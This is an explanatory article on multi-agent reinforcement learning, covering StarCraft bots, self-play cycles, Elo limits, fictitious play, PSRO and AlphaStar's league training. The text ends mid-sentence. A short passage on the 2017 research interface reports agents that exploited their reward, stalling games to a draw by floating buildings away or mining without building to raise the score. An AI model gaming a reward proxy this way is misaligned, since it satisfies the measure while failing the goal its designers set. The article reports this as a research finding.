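# Multi-agent AI systems: leagues and societies of agents that compete or cooperate, from StarCraft to language-model agents

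## Learning agents, games and StarCraft

A multi-agent AI system consists of several programs that act in the same environment and affect one another's results. Each program, called an agent, repeatedly observes its situation and chooses actions towards a goal. The agents may be rivals, teammates, or something in between. Some systems use many agents only during training, where they play against one another to produce a single strong player, while others deploy the whole group together.

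Two of the best-known ways of training groups of agents come from research on StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010. One is the league, a growing pool of current and past players, which Google's laboratory DeepMind used to train its program AlphaStar. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar had reached the top rank of the game's online ladder. The other way is a family of algorithms for teams that share one reward, which researchers tested on small StarCraft battles. Both use a few ideas from machine learning and game theory.

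### How an agent learns

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. In the systems covered here, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each possible action. The environment returns a number, called the reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, set this out in the standard notation. At step t the agent receives an observation s_t, selects an action a_t with probability π(a_t | s_t), and then receives a reward. It tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with each further step of delay shrinking a reward by a factor γ:

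G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

AlphaStar's main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given at the end of the match without discounting, so the return for that reward equalled the match result.

MegaBot, an entrant in competitions for StarCraft programs, makes a good small example because it learns only one thing. As Čertický and Churchill (2017), in *The Current State of StarCraft AI Competitions and Bots*, describe it, MegaBot hands each match to one of three existing bots and keeps a running value for each of them. After the match it moves the value of the bot it used towards the result:

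new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

In an illustrative example with α = 0.1, all three values start at zero, and MegaBot picks the bot with the highest value nine times in ten and picks at random otherwise. Before the first match, each bot has a one-in-three chance of playing. If the bot Skynet plays and wins, its value rises to 0.1, the other two stay at zero, and Skynet's chance of playing the next match rises to about 93%. If it then loses, its value falls to −0.01 and its chance of playing drops to about 3%.

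A table of three values is enough for three choices. It is hopeless for a game with more situations than anyone could list, so a neural network's policy needs a different update. Policy-gradient methods shift the network's weights, θ, in the direction

(G_t − v(s_t)) ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

The gradient on the right points towards weights that make the chosen action more likely. The bracket on the left sets the size and sign of the update. Since v(s_t) is the network's estimate of the return from that position, the bracket measures how much the actual return differs from the estimate. For a win, the bracket is 0.1 if the estimate was 0.9, and 1.5 if it was −0.5.

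In this plain form, a win makes every action in the match more likely, including the blunders, and these errors average out only over many matches. The credit assignment problem is to work out which action, or which agent, deserves credit for a shared result. It gets harder as matches grow longer and teams grow larger.

At the start of training, an agent that acts at random may never win, which leaves it with nothing to learn from. Imitation learning addresses this by training the network to predict what human players did in recorded matches. Vinyals and colleagues used 800,000 such recordings in their 2017 paper. Self-play supplies opponents by having the agent play current or past copies of itself, so they improve as fast as it does. Chess and Go programs became very strong this way, but in StarCraft plain self-play can cycle through strategies, with each new one beating the last and losing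 to an older one.

### Rivals, teammates and cases in between

Game theory sorts situations by how the players' payoffs relate. In the tables below, each cell lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second. The numbers are invented.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose an attacker builds either a ground army or an air force, and the defender prepares for one of them without seeing which is coming.

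| | Defender prepares for ground | Defender prepares for air |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker builds ground army** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| **Attacker builds air force** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. Against a defender who always prepares for ground, the best response is to build an air force. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. No cell of this table is an equilibrium, because the loser in every cell would do better by switching. In equilibrium, both sides choose between their two options at random with equal probability, and each averages a score of zero.

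A defender can exploit an attacker who strays from that mixture. If the attacker builds an air force 70% of the time, a defender who always prepares for air wins seven matches in ten and gains 0.4 a match on average. That gain measures the attacker's exploitability, which is how much an opponent trained specifically against a policy can gain by playing it. Exploitability is zero at the equilibrium, which is why designers of competitive agents care about equilibria.

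In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same payoff. For example, two units must each pick one of two targets, and destroying either target takes both units.

| | Unit 2 fires at tank | Unit 2 fires at marine |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit 1 fires at tank** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Unit 1 fires at marine** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the best response is always to match the partner. The table has an equilibrium in which both fire at the tank and another in which both fire at the marine. A pair that has settled on the marine is stuck with half the payoff, because neither unit gains by switching alone. (Mixing at random in the right proportions is an equilibrium too, and a worse one.)

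In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In a three-way match, for example, two weaker players can keep a truce while they fight the strongest, or they can raid each other.

| | Player 2 keeps truce | Player 2 raids |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps truce** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 raids** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Raiding is the best response to a truce (5 beats 3) and to a raid (1 beats 0). The only equilibrium is for both to raid, which gives each of them 1 instead of the 3 they would get from a truce. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A training method that reliably finds equilibria would give its designers a bad result here, although it would give them a good one in the attacker's game.

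### A StarCraft II match

Competitive matches are usually one against one, which makes them zero-sum. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, whose units and buildings differ enough that each race needs its own strategies. A player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather two resources, minerals and vespene gas. The player uses these to produce more workers, construct buildings that produce an army, and research better technology. A player who loses every building loses the match.

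StarCraft players don't take turns. At its fast setting, the game advances 22.4 times a second whether or not a player has done anything. A good player has to run the economy ("macro") and handle individual units in fights ("micro") at the same time. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to send a scout to find out whether the enemy is building an air force. A wrong guess in the second minute may not hurt a player until the armies meet in the eighth.

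Vinyals and colleagues write that a typical match lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions per player. Each AlphaStar action specified what to do (one of several hundred types), which units should do it, where, and when to next observe the game. This gave AlphaStar roughly 10^26 possible choices at each step. With an army of 50, the choice of units alone has about 10^15 possibilities, one for each subset.

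The 2017 research interface came with a much smaller figure, about 10^8 possible actions, for the same game with different controls. This figure counts mouse actions on a coarse screen. Dragging a selection box between any two points of an 84-by-84 grid, and choosing whether to add to the existing selection, already gives nearly 100 million possibilities.

### StarCraft programs before AlphaStar

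Buro and Churchill (2012), in *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions*, were drawn to these games because humans coped with their complexity and still beat the machines. They pointed out that complexity alone does not make a game worth studying. Commercial real-time strategy games rarely let outside programs play, so researchers first held contests on a free substitute from 2006 to 2009. In 2009 a programming library let outside programs play Brood War, the expansion of the original StarCraft. Its developers had reverse-engineered the game, and the library read and wrote the game's memory while it ran.

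The first competition followed in 2010. Most entrants divided the game into parts, such as economy, strategy and combat, and wrote rules by hand for many of them. These bots could be very good at one thing. The 2010 winner, Overmind, harassed its opponents with flying units and beat everyone. It did not return in 2011. According to *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* (Churchill, 2016), its team admitted that early attacks from any of the three races defeated it easily. The top three bots of 2011 beat one another in a ring: Skynet won 26 of 30 games against UAlbertaBot, which won 29 of 30 against Aiur, which won 19 of 30 against Skynet.

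The same narrowness made bots lose to strong human players. In a 2011 exhibition Skynet, that year's winner, lost easily to Oriol Vinyals, a former StarCraft professional who later became the first author of the AlphaStar paper. Vinyals changed his strategy in the middle of the game, and the bot could not adapt.

Six years later, Čertický and Churchill still put the best bots at amateur level. In 2017 the Korean professional Song Byung-gu beat a set of them 4–0, according to the BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*. The bots lost despite their speed, which Digital Trends put at up to 19,000 actions a minute, against a few hundred for the best humans. Machine learning had not yet taken over, and the bot that won the 2018 competition relied on hand-coded strategies. Asked how bots compared with experts, the competition's organiser, David Churchill, said, "We aren't even close,"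 in MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout*. AlphaStar was the first StarCraft bot to beat a professional, in test matches that DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) dates to December 2018.

### The 2017 research interface

DeepMind and Blizzard released SC2LE, a joint set of research tools for StarCraft II, in August 2017. It included official access to the game for programs, a Python toolkit, an initial 65,000 recorded human matches with many more to follow, and seven mini-games that isolate single skills (Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds, 2017, *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment*). With official support, researchers no longer depended on a reverse-engineered library and could train agents on recorded play at scale.

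The toolkit gives an agent a view and controls similar to a human player's. The agent receives simplified image layers that show terrain, unit types or health, rather than a list of everything in play, and it acts through about 300 functions modelled on the mouse and keyboard. In the first experiments, it acted about 180 times a minute, roughly the pace of an intermediate player.

In those experiments, the team trained three network designs on the full game against the easiest built-in opponent, with 100 training runs for each method, and no agent learned to win a single match. When the reward was a win, draw or loss, the most successful agent learned to lift its Terran buildings off and move them out of range until the 30-minute limit made the match a draw. When the reward was the game's running score, most agents left their workers mining and built nothing. Mining raises the score, so the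 learning algorithm was working, but the score was a poor substitute for winning as a reward.

Results on the mini-games were more mixed. In one small battle, the best agent averaged 101 points, against 41 for a novice human tester and 215 for a grandmaster. In the mini-game closest to the full game, where the player builds up a base and produces marines, the best trained agent averaged 6 marines and the tester 138. The best of many untrained random networks scored 8. The methods of 2017 could therefore handle short fights but not tasks that required a series of investments.

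### Two lines of research

StarCraft contains more than one multi-agent problem. Two players compete for the map, and each commands up to hundreds of units that have to work together. Research divided into work on competition between players and work on cooperation among a player's units.

AlphaStar plays whole matches. One network controls an entire side. It receives what all its units see and can give orders to any of them, so there is no teamwork between agents within an army. The agents in the population are rival players, and the hard problem is choosing which opponents to train against.

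*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) drops the game's economy and keeps only the fighting. In its small battles, every unit on one side is a separate agent that sees only its own surroundings, and the whole team receives one shared reward. The game's built-in scripted program controls the enemy. Win rates are easier to compare between laboratories because every team faces the same fixed opponent, whereas the strength of a competitive player depends on who else is playing. The drawback is that the opponent never adapts.

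The word "agent" therefore means an entire army in one line of work and a single soldier in the other. More recently, it has also come to mean a language-model agent, which is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, over many steps towards a goal. A game-playing network chooses among the moves of the one game it trained on, while a language model can apply general knowledge from text to tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, take instructions from people, and exchange messages with other agents in ordinary language.

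## Why self-play can go in circles

Self-play works well when a policy that beats the latest version of an agent also beats the older versions. This happens when skill is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In a non-transitive game, A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. The simplest example is rock-paper-scissors. The table gives the row player's score.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
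|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

StarCraft has similar rings. In a simplified version, a player opens with one of three plans: an early attack, early defences or a second base. The early attack puts all the money into cheap soldiers and beats an opponent who has spent it on a second base. Early defences stop the attack. But they lose to a second base, because they are no use against an opponent who doesn't attack, and the larger economy later pays for a larger army. Real players scout and adapt, so these match-ups are not certain. Even so, each of the three best bots of 2011 beat one of the other two and lost to the other.

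### How an agent cycles and forgets

Suppose an agent trains only against the latest version of itself. Once it learns to beat that version, the new policy becomes the opponent and training starts again.

| Version | Opening plan | Against the previous version | Against the version before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early attack | – | – |
| 2 | Early defences | Wins | – |
| 3 | Second base | Wins | Loses |
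| 4 | Early attack | Wins | Loses |

Version 4 plays the same strategy as version 1, even though each round of training produced a version that beat the one before it. A graph of the win rate against the current opponent would have shown steady progress.

Version 3 loses to version 1 because it has forgotten how to stop an early attack, which version 2 could do. There were no early attacks while version 3 was training against version 2, so no reward depended on stopping one. The updates that improved version 3's economy also changed the network weights behind the old skill, and nothing protected that skill. The AlphaStar team later measured this kind of forgetting in StarCraft.

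Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, trace the problem to an assumption built into self-play, that beating the last version means beating all the earlier ones. They illustrate it with the "disc game", in which an agent is just a point inside a circle. When agent v = (v₁, v₂) plays agent w = (w₁, w₂), v scores

v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

With a circle of radius 1, the best response to an opponent at (1, 0) is (0, −1), which wins by 1. Successive best responses are then (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) again. Smaller training steps don't help, because the direction of fastest improvement is always at right angles to the line from the centre to the agent. The agent therefore circles the centre without moving towards it, although only the agent at the centre is unbeatable.

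### Why one rating misleads

Researchers often rank players with Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each player has one number, r, and Elo predicts that player i beats player j with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Players with equal ratings each have a predicted 50% chance of winning, and a 200-point lead raises the higher-rated player's chance to 76%. After a match, the winner gains K × (1 − p) points and the loser drops by the same amount, where p is the winner's predicted chance of winning and K is usually 16 or 32. An upset therefore changes the ratings more than an expected win does.

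If one player always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors, and they meet equally often, each beats one opponent and loses to the other. All three therefore end up with the same Elo rating, and Elo predicts 50% for every match, although every result is certain. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) explain in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that this happens because the ratings settle when each player's predicted total of wins equals the actual total, and many different sets of results share the same totals.

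They also point out that copies of a weak opponent can inflate a rating. If a second scissors player joins the three above, rock gets an extra win and paper an extra loss. Rock's rating then settles about 92 points above scissors and 183 above paper, so Elo gives rock a 74% chance of beating paper, even though paper always wins. A training pool full of similar agents can distort ratings in the same way.

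Real Go programs can form a ring too, as earlier research found with two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. Balduzzi and colleagues used this ring to test Elo, fitting ratings to the three programs and five more versions of AlphaGo. They then tried an extended Elo that gives each player two more numbers and adds a disc-game term to the prediction.

| Match | Actual win rate of the first-named | Elo | Extended Elo |
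|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network v. AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network v. Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen v. AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The extended version predicted all three correctly, though a model with more numbers to adjust should fit better anyway. Elo can also rank players wrongly when there is no cycle, and *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) gives an example in a fully transitive game.

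### Measuring exploitability

Exploitability does not depend on a pool of players. In a symmetric zero-sum game such as rock-paper-scissors, it is the highest average score that any opponent can get against the policy. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays the same move scores, on average:

- with rock, ½ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × (+1) = 0
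- with paper, ½ × (+1) + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = +0.25
- with scissors, ½ × (−1) + ¼ × (+1) + ¼ × 0 = −0.25

The player's exploitability is therefore 0.25 points a game. The opponent cannot do better by mixing moves, because a mixture only averages these three scores. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, and one who plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

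Nobody can list every possible opponent in StarCraft, so researchers train an opponent to beat the agent and measure how often it wins. If the opponent rarely wins, the agent may be robust, or the training may have missed a weakness, so the result is only a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is.

### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951 to compute an equilibrium. In every round, each player makes the best response to the average of all the opponent's moves so far, rather than to the latest one. Berger notes in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's process updated the players' beliefs in a different order from the modern version, in which both players move at the same time. The example below uses the modern version. Both players start with rock, and when two moves look equally good, they stay with the one they played last, so both make the same moves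 throughout.

| After round | Latest move | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Exploitability of the average | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | Paper |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 | Paper |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 | Paper |
| 4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 | Scissors |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 3, 1 | 0.40 | Scissors |
| 10 | Scissors | 1, 3, 6 | 0.30 | Rock |
| 19 | Rock | 10, 3, 6 | 0.21 | Paper |
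| 31 | Paper | 10, 15, 6 | 0.16 | Scissors |
| 46 | Scissors | 10, 15, 21 | 0.13 | Rock |

After round 4, for instance, the average is 25% rock and 75% paper. Scissors scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 against it, so both players switch to scissors.

The players still cycle through the moves, in runs of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 rounds. But each run makes up a smaller share of the total, so the average approaches one third for each move. Only the average improves, and a player's move in any single round is as exploitable in round 46 as in round 1. A training method based on this idea therefore has to preserve its old policies in some form.

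Fictitious play in this form needs a list of every strategy, which is impossible to make for a long game. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, replaced the list with learning from sampled matches. In fictitious self-play, each agent learns two policies. It uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response to its opponents' average behaviour, and supervised learning to imitate its own average behaviour. It then adds the new response to its average with a small weight.

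Continue from round 4 above, but suppose that the learned response is imperfect and plays scissors only 80% of the time, with rock and paper at 10% each. With a weight of one fifth, the new average is

0.8 × (25%, 75%, 0%) + 0.2 × (10%, 10%, 80%) = (22%, 62%, 16%)

and its exploitability is 0.62 − 0.22 = 0.40. If the agent learns the same imperfect response in the next two rounds, with weights of a sixth and a seventh, exploitability falls to 0.33 and then to 0.29. Here the errors do no harm, because they add equal amounts of rock and paper. There is also a general result that covers imperfect responses, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) credits to Leslie and Collins. In their poker experiments, Heinrich and colleagues reached approximate equilibria.

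### What the guarantees cover

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies in fictitious play converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. If the game is also symmetric, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent.

Her proof does not guarantee fast convergence. In the example above, exploitability shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play always converges at least this fast. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found much slower cases, but these relied on an adversary breaking ties in the most harmful way. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, built a game with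 ten moves per player in which no ties occur after the first step and the rate is only 1/t^(1/3).

*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) shows that fictitious play can converge arbitrarily slowly. For every whole number k ≥ 2, there is a game with (k+1)² − 5 moves per player in which exploitability falls at a rate of 1/t^(1/k), where t is the number of rounds. With k = 4, each player has 20 moves, and cutting exploitability to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. Because these games are built to be hard, the result is weak evidence about typical games, but it rules out a useful speed guarantee for all zero-sum games.

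Outside two-player zero-sum games, fictitious play can fail to converge at all. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts that in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in which it never reaches equilibrium. The runs of repeated moves lengthen so quickly that each player's average play keeps swinging. According to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), bad tie-breaking can prevent convergence even when each player has only two moves.

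Fictitious play converges in games where all players share one payoff, but the result may be poor. In the earlier example of two units choosing a target, if both start by firing at the marine, they will fire at it forever, because that is each unit's best response to the other's past choices. In the truce game, both players soon settle on raiding.

### Policy-Space Response Oracles

Fictitious play gives equal weight to everything an opponent has ever done, including early blunders. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned the choice of weights into a replaceable part of a general algorithm, Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO). An "oracle" here is a procedure that returns a best response. PSRO works as follows:

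1. Start with one policy for each player.
2. Play the policies against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to compute a mixture over the policies in the population.
4. Train a new policy with reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from this mixture.
5. Add the new policy to the population, play the missing matches, and go back to step 3.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the population starts with rock and the mixture in step 3 is the Nash equilibrium of the table. The best response to rock is paper. With only rock and paper in the table, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next policy is scissors. The table now has all three moves, and its equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No policy beats that mixture, so the algorithm stops. An agent that trained only against its latest version would have gone from scissors back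 to rock.

Several older methods differ from one another only in step 3.

| Mixture over the population | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| All weight on the newest policy | Iterated best response, which can cycle |
| Equal weight on every past policy | Fictitious play |
| Nash equilibrium of the payoff table | Double oracle |

Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game if every response is exact. In the worst case it has to add every strategy first, as it did with rock-paper-scissors. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate responses, so the guarantee does not apply to StarCraft. An equilibrium mixture also gives no weight to some opponents, and a new policy trained against that mixture may play badly against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy in the population a small minimum weight.

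Filling the payoff table takes a lot of computation too. With K policies for each of n players, the table has Kⁿ entries, and each entry requires enough matches to estimate the payoff. A population of 900 agents has about 400,000 pairings. Lanctot and colleagues also built a parallel version that trains a fixed number of policies at once and estimates the weights during play, without storing the table. It needs less memory but only approximates PSRO, because each policy trains against slightly outdated copies of the others.

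### Splitting a game into skill and cycles

How much of this machinery a game needs depends on how cyclic the game is. In their 2019 paper, Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric zero-sum game between agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part:

score of v against w = f(v) − f(w) + cyclic part

Here f(v) is v's average score against all agents, which acts as a rating. The cyclic part is what remains of one agent's score against another after subtracting the difference in their ratings, and it averages to zero for each agent across all opponents.

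For example, each bot in the ring of 2011 StarCraft bots can be scored in a match-up by its win rate minus 50, in percentage points. Averaging each bot's scores over all three bots, with 0 for a bot against itself, gives ratings of +7.8 for Skynet, +3.3 for UAlbertaBot and −11.1 for Aiur.

| Match | Score | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet v. UAlbertaBot | +36.7 | +4.4 | +32.2 |
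| UAlbertaBot v. Aiur | +46.7 | +14.4 | +32.2 |
| Aiur v. Skynet | +13.3 | −18.9 | +32.2 |

The cyclic part is larger than any difference in ratings, so a rating would be a poor guide to these matches. But each pair played only 30 games, so Aiur's 19 wins against Skynet could be luck. The split between ratings and cycles also depends on which agents are in the table. A bot that loses to all three might turn out to be part of a cycle that includes a bot nobody has built yet.

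Balduzzi and colleagues used this analysis to design a variant of PSRO that encourages variety. Each policy with weight in the equilibrium trains only against the policies it already beats or ties with. Training against a policy that beats it would make it less distinct. For example, training rock against paper makes rock more like scissors, so the population loses a style.

The variant was tested on two games about dividing resources. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player secretly splits 10 coins over three areas, and the higher bid wins each area. With equal amounts of training, the new variant beat PSRO with equal weights and PSRO with equilibrium weights, and self-play came last. That ranking compared the PSRO variants' whole populations with only the final agent from self-play. When self-play also kept all its past agents, it slightly outperformed the two older PSRO variants in Blotto,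 so keeping old agents accounted for much of the benefit there.

### The spinning-top claim

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that the strategies in games people enjoy can be pictured as a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything, wide in the middle where many styles counter one another, and narrow again towards the best play.

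In an idealised version, the game consists of layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Cycles occur only within a layer. Suppose the population contains a whole layer, such as rock, paper and scissors, and each new strategy must beat every member of the population. No strategy from that layer can do this, because it would at best tie with the identical strategy already in the population, so the new strategy must come from a higher layer. If the population held only one strategy at a time, training could cycle through the same layer forever.

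Czarnecki and colleagues proved that training of this kind reaches the top if the population is at least as large as the widest layer it has to pass through. If training starts above the widest layer, the layers shrink as the agents improve, and a smaller population is enough. Imitating human players provides such a start, which is one reason to begin with recorded matches.

Real games lack such clean layers, so the team put all strategies with positive weight in the game's Nash equilibrium into a top cluster. They then removed those strategies, solved the remaining game to find the next cluster, and repeated the process. For games such as Connect Four and Go on a tiny board, they built about 1,000 agents per game with varying amounts of look-ahead, including some that tried to lose. The clusters were largest at intermediate skill levels.

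They then simulated training by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but in almost all the games, training reached the strongest agent once the population was above a critical size. In the disc game no population size was large enough, while a purely transitive game needed only a single agent.

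*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in human games from two online chess servers, and its simulated training converged with populations of 50 or more. *JiangJun* (2023) also found the shape in over 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

### How well its assumptions hold

The proof assumes that training can always find a strategy that beats every member of the population, if one exists. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee this. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that training may also find a policy that beats the whole population with a narrow trick but loses to almost every other opponent, and that nobody can determine the required population size without searching the entire game.

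These cycles can be very long. Czarnecki and colleagues consider strategies that first use harmless moves to signal an identity to each other, then look up in a shared table which of them should win, and play to that result. If both players can send n bits before the result is settled, the game contains a cycle of at least 2ⁿ strategies, rounded down. That gives 47 for tic-tac-toe and at least 2^1000 for Go. For ten minutes of StarCraft, they put n at 36,000 or more, assuming 60 actions a second. At the game's actual 22.4 steps a second, one bit per step gives an n of about 13,000, and a cycle of 2^13,000 strategies is still far larger than any population of agents. People don't play such strategies, so the practical hope is that training starts above their skill level and never falls back to it.

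The evidence for StarCraft itself is weak. It comes from the 900 agents in AlphaStar's final league, and Czarnecki and colleagues warn that it shows the shape of that league rather than of the game. Later agents trained to beat the early ones, which never trained to defend themselves, so the early agents look as if they were trying to lose. The cycles appeared as training added exploiters, agents that look for weaknesses in others. Sampling also matters in the other games, because a large cluster can't show up at a skill level where few strategies were sampled.

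Hidden information may be the biggest problem. Chess, Go and Xiangqi players see the whole board. In Blotto, where players hide their choices, the clusters kept growing towards the top, because stronger players have to mix more plans to stay unpredictable. A three-card version of poker showed a similar pattern. StarCraft players also hide their openings, so the top of the game may be much wider than in the spinning-top picture, and a population would have to stay large to cover it.

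## How the AlphaStar league trains its players

AlphaStar's training keeps old policies as opponents, as fictitious play does, but it changes how often each one plays and adds agents trained only to find weaknesses. DeepMind had found that fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong agents in StarCraft II. Training begins with networks that imitate human players. Twelve agents then start from these networks and improve in the league by playing one another and frozen copies from earlier in training.

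### Imitating human players

Vinyals and colleagues trained one AlphaStar network for each StarCraft race to predict a player's next action. They used 971,000 recorded matches by players in the top 22% of Blizzard's rating system.

The network picks the parts of an action in sequence, with each choice depending on the earlier ones, because 10^26 possible actions are too many to list one by one. If it has chosen to put up a building, for example, it then chooses which worker should build it and where. The network also has a memory, so an enemy building it scouted in the second minute can still affect its choices in the eighth.

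A second round of imitation used only the winner's play from 16,000 matches, each won by someone rated above 6,200, roughly the top 0.1% of players. In matches between two Protoss players, this raised the network's win rate against the game's "elite" built-in opponent from 87% to 96%. At this stage, though, the team wanted a network that knew many ways to play more than a strong one. The finished networks could build every unit in the game and varied their play from match to match.

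### The strategy statistic z

Two human players in the same early position may have quite different plans. A network that imitates both without knowing their plans may start on one and drift into the other. AlphaStar's network therefore receives a further input, called z, which summarises a strategy taken from a human match. It has two parts:

- the build order, which lists the first 20 buildings and units that the player made
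- the cumulative statistics, which record the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that were present during the match

During imitation, the network received the z of the match it was copying, so it learned how people carry out a given plan. In 10% of cases the team set z to zero, which also taught the network to play without a prescribed plan. AlphaStar later played human opponents with z set to zero.

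During reinforcement learning, the main agents, which eventually play people, receive a z drawn at random from the human data and can earn extra reward for following it. For the build order, the reward depends on the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into another. If z begins "Pylon, Gateway, Assimilator, Cybernetics Core" and the agent builds "Pylon, Gateway, Gateway, Cybernetics Core", the distance is 1 because one replacement makes the lists match. For the cumulative statistics, the reward depends on the Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ. If z includes Void Rays and the agent never builds one, the distance increases by 1.

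Each type of extra reward applies only 25% of the time, so a main agent also gets plenty of practice at playing only to win. According to *TStarBot-X* (2020), a later StarCraft league project, only AlphaStar's main agents used z, which left the exploiters free to settle on a single strategy.

### Why exploration fails without human data

Imitation gives the agent some wins to learn from, but the agent can learn a new strategy only if it sometimes plays that strategy well enough to win.

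Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. An air force might be better in the long run, but the agent has no practice with one, so its first attempts lose more often than its usual play. The updates then make the agent less likely to build air units. It is also very unlikely to find a complete air strategy by chance. If the strategy took 20 particular decisions, and the agent made each of them 10% of the time, it would play the whole sequence once in 10^20 matches.

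Strategies that the agent already knows can disappear in the same way. After imitation training, an agent can use several mixtures of units, but some are easier to improve than others. Reinforcement learning concentrates on the easy ones, so the others get less practice and become even weaker by comparison. DeepMind concluded that even a strong league had almost no chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge.

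Starting from the imitation network and rewarding the agent for following z both help. The third measure is a penalty for moving away from the human-trained policy. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. One way to write it is

divergence = Σ_a π_human(a) × log(π_human(a) / π_now(a))

where the sum runs over the possible actions a, π_human is the policy after imitation and π_now is the current one. Suppose the human-trained policy chooses ground units 90% of the time and air units 10% of the time.

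| Current policy | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 90% ground, 10% air | 0 |
| 80% ground, 20% air | 0.04 |
| 99.9% ground, 0.1% air | 0.37 |

Doubling the use of air units adds little to the penalty, while nearly abandoning them adds ten times as much. The agent can still change its habits if that wins enough matches, but dropping a human strategy altogether adds a lot to the penalty. This form of the penalty would go to infinity if the policy gave zero probability to something people do.

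The penalty applies throughout training. It also discourages good strategies that people rarely use, so the agent needs stronger evidence from its results to adopt them. In return, its training covers the kinds of play that human opponents are likely to choose. The human data may also have made AlphaStar's play fairer. It could select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, but it seemed to make little use of this ability, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to its having started by learning from human data.

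### Learning from the matches

Each agent trains on two groups of machines. The first group plays matches with the current network and sends the results to the second, which updates the network's weights. The first group fetches the new weights every 10 seconds, and the second uses each piece of data twice, so some of the data always comes from a slightly older policy.

To correct for this, the update to the policy multiplies by a ratio:

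ρ = min(probability under the current policy / probability under the older policy, 1)

If the older policy chose an action with a probability of 20% and the current one gives it 5%, the action counts for a quarter of its usual weight. If the current policy gives it 40%, the ratio of the new probability to the old is 2, but the weight is capped at 1 so that no single action can cause a huge update.

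Vinyals and colleagues also added a method called the upgoing policy update, or UPGO, which eases the credit assignment problem by sparing good actions in matches that end in a loss. It replaces the return with

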